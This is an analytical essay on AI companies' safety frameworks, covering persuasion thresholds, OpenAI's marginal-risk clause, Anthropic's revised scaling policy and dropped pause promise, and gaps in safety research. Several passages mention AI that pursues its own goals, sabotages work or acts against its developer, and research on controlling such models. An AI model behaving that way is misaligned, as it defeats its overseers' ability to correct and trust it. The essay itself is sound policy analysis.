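In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a version of it to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them either to talk to an AI that tries to steer them or to use no AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour.

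Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory". It recommends fairly modest security for models that reach it, on the grounds that the harm would be slow and society could defend itself. OpenAI had similar reasons for not tracking persuasion at all. The two companies seem to agree on the facts but disagree about whether a slow, partly reversible harm belongs on the list of tracked dangers. In April, Google also added lower thresholds to catch less extreme dangers earlier, but not for manipulation.

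Between OpenAI's change and Google's, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that starts with these four and requires the company to look for other risks specific to its model.

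Persuasion returned to one of OpenAI's own documents in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU code and a new California law. The framework covers all four of the code's risks, and its examples of harmful manipulation include influence operations and election interference. It also counts much smaller disasters, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But OpenAI set three tiers of danger for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, which it thinks it can best handle by monitoring models after release. OpenAI (2026) said that its older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. That framework still omits persuasion, and neither framework sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must add safeguards.

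| Framework | Other dangers covered | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking | No category |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, self-improvement | Removed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Mentioned, with no commitment |
| EU code, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control | Listed |
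| xAI, August 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control | No separate category |
| Google, April 2026 | CBRN weapons, hacking, AI research and misalignment | Exploratory threshold |
| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control | Listed, with no tiers |

Before revising its policy in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that very persuasive models might be dangerous but thought persuasion was too poorly understood to make commitments about. Chen and colleagues later found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those they tested and xAI's Grok the least. If companies chose which dangers to cover based on how persuasive their own models were, Anthropic would have had the strongest reason to cover persuasion.

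### What nearly every list leaves out

None of the frameworks in the table has a category for emotional dependence on chatbots, lost jobs or everyday mistakes, although these could affect far more people than a biological attack would. Each could arguably be large enough to count as severe. If AI put five million people earning $60,000 a year out of work, they would lose $300 billion in wages annually. If bad advice seriously harmed one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in a year, that would be 8,000 people.

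These harms do not meet OpenAI's other criteria. Job losses usually build up over years, and governments can compensate or retrain people. Bad medical advice existed long before 2021, and a company can correct a model that gives it, although the correction comes too late for anyone already hurt. Emotional dependence also develops slowly, and it is hard to tell how much of it a chatbot caused. OpenAI's legal framework also excludes most such harm because it counts deaths and damage from a single incident, so each of eight thousand separate injuries would count as its own small incident.

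One good argument for a short list is that testing before release is most valuable when nobody can repair the damage afterwards. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot in a few days, as OpenAI did with HH, but it can't withdraw instructions for a virus that someone has already used. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. A longer list might also include dangers that a company tracks in name only, as OpenAI did with "unknown unknowns".

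That argument holds only if the other safety work is just as firm, and that work had let HH through. OpenAI later promised to let personality problems block a launch. This would give flattery serious weight outside the framework, but outsiders can't check such a promise as easily as a published threshold.

### How far money explains the lists

The dangers these frameworks list mostly come from a few malicious users or from an AI that escapes control, while those they omit mostly come from ordinary customers using the product as intended. A company loses very few customers by blocking questions about nerve gas, but trying to prevent dependence or job losses would require it to discourage the use it charges for. Commercial pressure would produce lists much like the existing ones, but so would a sincere focus on sudden catastrophes, so we can't tell from the lists which of the two shaped them.

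Persuasion is also unusually hard to remove from a chatbot without hurting sales. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to the amount of information it provides, with about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When they limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, it did no better than debaters they had coached, but hardly anyone would pay for a chatbot with those limits. Under OpenAI's first framework, the company could not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk, so a high persuasion score could have held up a valuable product. OpenAI therefore had a financial motive to drop the category, but no internal record has emerged showing that anyone acted on it.

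In April 2025, OpenAI cited its experience and research in general, but no new finding that persuasion was less dangerous than it had thought. Later studies partly support its decision, because they found that persuasion's effects fade and that warnings weaken them, but OpenAI could not have relied on those studies at the time.

Other facts don't fit a financial explanation well. Google competes with OpenAI for the same customers and earns far more from advertising, yet it added manipulation to its framework. OpenAI turned away political campaigns, which might have paid well for a persuasive chatbot. The clearest change came from law. OpenAI listed manipulation again in a document it wrote to satisfy regulators, without any sign that its commercial interests had changed.

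Cost has a more visible effect on how much protection companies require against each category of danger. In its framework, Google weighs security against "costs to innovation" and concludes that the danger of manipulation doesn't justify large costs. For an AI that could fully automate the work of the researchers who build it, Google recommends exceptional security despite those costs, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt that level of security.

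## What happens to a safety commitment when competitors do not match it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made some of their safety plans depend on what competitors do. They argue that a careful company can lose customers to a careless one without making anybody safer. That may be true, but such plans also give every company a reason to do less as soon as one of them does.

### OpenAI's marginal risk clause

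In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned for the possibility that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that category, on three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change won't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
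2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT for help with a weapon, and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so 10 succeed. A rival then releases an equally capable model that stops only half. If all 990 people ChatGPT turned away try the rival, 495 of them succeed, for a total of 505. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards to stop only 90%, 100 people succeed with ChatGPT and 450 of the other 900 succeed with the rival, for a total of 550.

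OpenAI has let ten times as many people through its filters as before, but this has raised the overall total by only 9%. OpenAI itself decides whether 9% is "meaningful". Relaxing the filters is defensible in some situations, because strict filters also turn away biologists with ordinary questions, and that is harder to justify if the filters no longer prevent much harm.

Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement more easily than OpenAI's estimate of overall risk. The third condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but the minimum still depends on the most careless developer. If every company adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

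### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and deployment. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

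Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund point out in a footnote that Anthropic widened the exception in the second version. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic also made a serious case to the US government for regulation. So by October 2024 Anthropic's promise already depended on its competitors, much as OpenAI's later would.

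Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; written arguments replace fixed tests; full testing every six months instead of three |
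| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped; roadmap and Risk Reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
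| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |

Anthropic made the change about insiders in the same month that it first put its Level 3 safeguards into effect. It argued that the main danger was many people tricking the model into helping them, and that the few employees who could steal the model added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the new standard easier to meet just as Anthropic became bound by it.

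### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists both side by side for each threshold, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

The columns differ most for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks any developer with such a model should make a strong argument that no well-resourced government could steal it and no malicious employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it to cause a catastrophe. On its own, Anthropic promises to run ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. These measures take real effort, but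 Anthropic could complete them all, still be unable to make the strong argument, and release the model anyway.

Anthropic therefore still treats the danger as a legitimate risk that deserves money and staff. But the danger no longer automatically stops a product, so Anthropic has in effect moved it to a lower risk category. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and it still promises unconditionally to maintain the Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list without explanation and added sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily.

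Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and grades its own progress. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work needs cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from across the company, and "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Under the old policy, a launch was supposed to wait when safety and commercial priorities conflicted, whereas under the roadmap the pressure to put safety first comes from the embarrassment of missing a published goal.

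Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it must state how dangerous its models are in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the danger from other companies' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If this added danger, or marginal risk, plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In such cases, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

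Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. It could cut just as much from a report on a less capable model without needing outside review.

### When does a pause make the world safer?

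Anthropic justifies the new policy mainly by arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A pause would make the world safer only if the risk Anthropic adds by continuing is greater than the extra risk that would come from everyone else if it paused.

Suppose other companies' AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic's adds 1 percentage point, for a total of 6%. If Anthropic pauses, that 1 point goes away, but its customers and investors move to less careful companies, which adds 0.3 points, and the world loses some of Anthropic's safety research, which adds another 0.1. The pause therefore lowers the total risk to 5.4%.

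If Anthropic's safeguards are so good that its models add only 0.2 percentage points of risk, the total risk before a pause is 5.2%. A pause with the same side effects would cause Anthropic to give up its business and raise the total risk to 5.4%.

A pause might also change what others do. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. If a pause had a 10% chance of halving the remaining 5.4%, the expected total would fall to 5.13%, just below the 5.2% from carrying on. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expects that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, which would make *d* larger.

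The length of a pause matters too. Rivals can't take over much of a market in six weeks, so *d* may be small for a short delay that gives engineers time to repair a safeguard. Anthropic's argument is strongest against an open-ended pause, possibly lasting years, which the old policy could have required.

Four companies could all follow this reasoning and end up with a bad result. Suppose each adds 0.5 points of risk, and any company that paused alone would cause 0.8 points elsewhere. None of them pauses, and together they add 2 points. If all four paused, none could gain from another's pause, and the 2 points would disappear. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes, and it is a better argument for rules that bind everyone than for carrying on.

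Williams and Freund made this point soon after the change, when they thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning implied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast those companies develop AI.

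### Who estimates *d*?

Nobody can measure *a* or *d* directly, and Anthropic profits if *d* is large, because that would justify continuing to build and sell models. The stakes have also grown. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting itself to investors on 10 November 2026, ahead of a planned public share sale.

Anthropic's staff could get the answer wrong in good faith. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, the agents were off by 26% to 30% in their own side's favour, even in private. Suppose a neutral expert would put *a* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.3, so that Anthropic should pause. If its staff underestimated *a* by 30% and overestimated *d* by 26%, they would arrive at 0.28 and 0.38 and conclude that they should carry on.

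They could also leave out the extra danger created if Anthropic's success makes its rivals hurry, which belongs in *a*. Amodei writes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards better safety practices more strongly when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy draws others into races towards both safety and superintelligence. He considers this a bad bargain because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

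Amodei says Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations where *d* should be small. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

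These promises follow the argument's logic, but they put the burden of proof on those who argue for caution. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is unsure how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know. Companies guard their unreleased models closely, so they could fail to recognise a chance to slow down together.

Anthropic also says it will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a launch for that. Williams and Freund write that the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if competitors didn't match them, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

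### Unclear tests, slow governments and impossible safeguards

Anthropic (2026) cited competition, but also said that its thresholds had turned out to be much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

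Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some safeguards were more than any one company could provide alone. RAND, a research institute, says security that could withstand the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

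Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. A promise that nobody can keep isn't much use, which is a good reason to change the old rules. But that doesn't show that continuing to develop models is safe, because a company's inability to protect a model from theft is also a reason not to build it.

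Williams and Freund also report an argument that Anthropic's old policy discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger an expensive safeguard or a pause, the company had an incentive not to admit it.

By February 2026, it had become hard to judge whether a model had crossed a key threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a much higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

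It looks as if Anthropic changed the commitment just before it would have applied, but the timing is weaker evidence of a motive than it first seems. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year earlier. A long-planned change can still be convenient, however.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

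Some critics felt betrayed by the new policy. They said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the company was binding itself, and that people had taken jobs or supported the company partly for that reason. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards, not to remove the promise to stop. Several argued that a company can't commit itself to anything if it can rewrite its commitments when they become inconvenient.

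Karnofsky replied that he had never expected a voluntary pause to be a main benefit of these policies. He had hoped they would push companies to build safeguards and give lawmakers something to copy. He also expected the first version of a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and he regretted that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a one-sided commitment.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and didn't correct that impression. A careful reader could have known from the exception that the promise was conditional. But Anthropic didn't invoke the exception. In version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Using the exception would have required Anthropic to say that a particular competitor's model was dangerous and to press the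 government to respond. Rewriting the policy removed the promise for all future models without requiring Anthropic to do either.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They describe three options. Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest, weaker promise is better than one it would break.

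This defence is persuasive about what Anthropic should have said in 2026, but it doesn't excuse letting people rely on a stronger promise before then. It also leaves out some middle options. For instance, Anthropic could have promised a pause of fixed length, which would have given rivals less time to take its customers. Williams and Freund themselves suggest others, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

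They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. Even an insincere promise had some value, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A company that says in a long report that the risk is too high, and then goes ahead, would probably attract less attention.

### Revisions and practice since February 2026

Anthropic's later revisions were stricter in some ways and looser in others. In April it gave its trust the power to request an outside review, whether or not the normal conditions are met. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The new wording is stricter because it starts at damage comparable to Covid-19, but looser because the model must be able to replace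 one of the world's few leading specialists.

In July Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see a complete Risk Report, and now requires that at least 200 employees see it. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. That is a reasonable security measure, but it reduces the number of people who could notice that the public version omits something important.

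The same revision tightened the definition of a highly capable model, which also determines when outside review and the promises about competitors apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, they would achieve about an 81-fold improvement instead. Anthropic decided that this second test isn't met if AI does a great deal to speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady, reasoning that progress may then continue at the same rate. Before either test is met, a company could still become heavily dependent on AI researchers that it can't fully check.

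Anthropic has done more than the policy requires in some areas. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report about automated research, although the rules didn't yet require outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters almost three months early. In October it set itself a January 2027 deadline for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

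Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, disclosed a safety failure at the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors for eleven months, and that Anthropic gave itself a worse safety rating than in February. The policy deserves credit for the disclosure, but the failure involved the kind of protection Anthropic had promised to maintain whatever its rivals did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the August report, and thinks it should do so next time.

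Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But on 30 November he announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks to develop new protections. He said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

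Nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, and just as it was courting investors, Anthropic chose to delay a release. This counts against the idea that it dropped the promise so that it would never have to slow down. But *d* is smallest for short release delays like this one, and rivals, customers and regulators could not have counted on the delay in advance.

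## Which AI risks do companies' own researchers study?

OpenAI tracks a danger in its safety framework only if it has a test for the danger or can build one. AI companies employ many of the people who could invent these tests, so the topics those researchers choose affect which dangers can later delay a launch.

### Work before and after release

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model then sorted these into eight topics by title and abstract. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each got a share of the credit.

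The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Developers do most of this work before release. Companies published increasingly on these topics, but little in any year on policy or the effects of products already in use. They also paid less attention to bias than before and left most of that work to universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. About 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. Four of the subjects compare as follows, with each group's share of its own papers in brackets:

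| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Commercial pressure could easily explain the figures for accuracy. Customers notice invented facts, so a company that reduces them has a better product to sell. Companies wrote about as many papers on accuracy as on the other three subjects combined, while universities wrote more than four times as many on the other three as on accuracy. But commercial pressure doesn't explain the figures for behaviour, because universities have no chatbot to sell and gave these harms the same tiny share of their papers. No paper on behaviour from either group covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

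The counts are rough. The search terms for behaviour included "sycophancy" and "addictive" but not "loneliness" or "dependence". Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, although companies describe some of their persuasion tests there. They also didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they are inconsistent about which language model sorted the papers. The counts also don't cleanly separate work before release from work after it. When they had two AI models check the testing papers, between 15% and 35% dealt substantially with products in use, and the share was about the same for companies and universities.

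### Neglected safety topics in 2024

An earlier, narrower count covered research into preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into 11 topics by hand and used a language model to check the results.

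Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models on people's judgements, and 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's reasoning from its internal numbers. Only one was about "model organisms", simple models that researchers build to misbehave so they can study the problem. None was mainly about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

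Delaney and colleagues then judged how much each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback did well on all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Model organisms did badly, because research on them might alarm the public and give lawmakers a reason to regulate. If a product later caused harm, the research might also help a court find the company negligent by showing that the company had known of the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and new kinds of AI that would be safe by design.

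The authors based these ratings on their own judgement and deliberately left out the values of companies' staff, which may also have mattered. For example, Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, although few customers would notice such work, and its researchers pioneered model organisms despite the poor incentives.

A count like this also goes out of date quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling AI that undermines its safeguards, but by April 2025, nine months after the period they studied ended, OpenAI had put such AI on its framework's research list. Some gaps were smaller than they looked. Google DeepMind had published relevant work on interacting AI systems, but the search missed it because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right words.

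### Deskilling and addiction

Delaney and colleagues would have left out any paper on dependence on chatbots, because it fell outside their question. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked specifically for work on two such harms, deskilling and addiction. Deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill that someone has handed over to AI, and addiction is use that a person can't control despite its bad effects.

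Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents for seven families of models from American and Chinese companies, covering 2022 to 2025. The companies regularly discussed hate speech, dangerous content and hacking but said very little about deskilling or addiction. Papers at leading AI conferences showed the same gap. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety and 10 concerned effects on people's thinking or mental health. Across four years of proceedings, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

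They suggest five reasons:

- The law already requires companies to deal with matters such as discrimination and illegal content.
- Customers prefer a product that is accurate and inoffensive.
- It is easier to spot a hateful sentence than a slow change in a person.
- Researchers choose problems on which they can make progress and publish soon.
- Universities follow the industry's lead because it has more money, computing power and staff.

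Chalkidis and Søgaard say in a footnote that this list is "heavily based on our perception", and they didn't test any of the reasons.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also had too many conference papers to check the keyword matches by hand. AI conferences are an unlikely place to find research on deskilling, since doctors and psychologists mostly publish elsewhere. They describe a study of doctors who did colonoscopies less well after getting used to help from AI.

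Some of the other research they describe involved AI companies. In one experiment, 52 novice programmers did coding tasks, and those who had an AI assistant understood the code less well afterwards. Alex Tamkin, one of the study's two authors, also worked on Anthropic's tool for analysing users' conversations. OpenAI took part in the MIT study of heavy ChatGPT use. It also worked with the National Bureau of Economic Research on a report about what people use ChatGPT for. Zoë Hitzig, the economist who later resigned over advertising, co-wrote that report. Companies had therefore done some research on these subjects, but until 2025 they seldom mentioned them when they assessed a new model.

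### How a missing test becomes a missing category

If researchers write 500 questions about making biological weapons, a company can test each new model on them in an afternoon and track the rise in scores. It can then choose a score at which it will strengthen safeguards, and a reviewer can check whether a model has reached it.

To test for deskilling, a company would have to compare volunteers who use the model with others who don't, over enough time for a skill to fade. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study that followed people writing essays over four months, and a company may have replaced the model by the end of such a study. Without a result, the company has no score to base a threshold on, so deskilling fails OpenAI's measurability criterion and stays off the list. No launch then depends on the answer, and product teams have little reason to pay for a better test. Strauss and colleagues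 see a similar limit in companies' existing tests, which cover only what researchers "already know how to measure".

Companies can break out of this circle. OpenAI was already studying emotional dependence with MIT before it released HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT. After withdrawing HH, it also built tests that simulate long conversations.

OpenAI would not add deskilling to its main list just because a good test for it existed, since the harm is slow and people can often relearn a skill. A company can also list a danger it cannot test well if it already thinks the danger is severe, because it can treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Anthropic, for example, could not tell from its biology tests whether the risk was high or low, but it kept its safeguards against biological weapons.

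### Is money the reason?

The most direct evidence that commercial pressure can affect which risks companies study comes from interviews. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 10 people from for-profit and non-profit AI developers. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Reuel and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 3, how much detail the reports developers published with 186 models gave on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental harm.

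Environmental impact is the clearest case. Developers knew how to report it because they had done so in earlier years, but they reported much less after the third quarter of 2023. Another interviewee explained that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Reporting on bias also fell, but an interviewee blamed the political climate for that. The average score for bias reporting recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, though that quarter included only 11 models.

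The scores are also evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Reports from non-profit developers averaged 0.56, the same as those from companies, and reports from universities averaged only 0.77. Developers with little or nothing to sell also said very little, so something else must be holding them back. Interviewees mentioned a lack of staff and good tests.

The staff shortage is partly a shortage of skills, since people who are good at training models may not know how to run a four-month study of human volunteers. That is an obstacle for a small non-profit, but OpenAI was able to find partners at MIT when it wanted to study its users.

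Researchers' beliefs also affect which risks they study. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' research agenda partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that puts unlikely but catastrophic dangers first, which they plainly dislike. But a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone has a good reason to study that risk before AI flattery, whether or not doing so helps sales.

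Companies might also leave some subjects to universities as a sensible division of labour. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators gave far more detail than developers, scoring an average of 2.64 against 0.77. The comparison is biased towards outsiders, because the researchers found many of the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects. Outsiders also can't see a company's energy bills or its users' conversations, so they can't do all of the evaluation themselves.

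Safety papers led by other institutions are not always independent of the companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 42 safety papers led by Google DeepMind and 107 with at least one author from there. Chalkidis and Søgaard fear that such partnerships could spread the companies' priorities to other institutions, but Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers in their sample written jointly by the companies and universities.

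All these counts miss unpublished work. A company may withhold a paper on defending a model because it could help attackers, or a safety method that also makes models more capable because it could help a competitor. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly for competitive reasons. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which also relies on public information, says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which people can already write a paper. A company with no papers on addiction may still be studying it, but outsiders would have no published work to check.

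Companies' public statements can also differ sharply from their scientists' publications. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk of AI, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against people's goals or values. Strauss and colleagues found almost the reverse priorities in research papers. The two samples differ, since OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares and so were not among the 13. The contrast may also arise because annual reports are partly legal documents and discrimination is already illegal in many places. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger that developers will race to release AI at the expense of safety.

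*Legal exposure* can encourage research or discourage it. Laws against discrimination give a company a reason to look for bias before a court does. But if a company finds that its chatbot is addictive, it has produced evidence for the people who sue it. A court filing revealed to the public Facebook's experiment with people who gave up the site for a week. Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about how people use their products "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". They propose legal protection for companies that share such data with researchers. That would also help test the explanation, because if protected companies still didn't study addiction, fear of lawsuits could not be the main reason.

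## When does a firm uphold a risk category that costs it money?

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability for years and had a written rule about what to do if a model became too good at hacking. In August, a valuable new model called Astra did alarmingly well on those tests. OpenAI restricted work on the model within a day, though it could have waited for better proof, as Merck did with Vioxx.

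### OpenAI's Astra model

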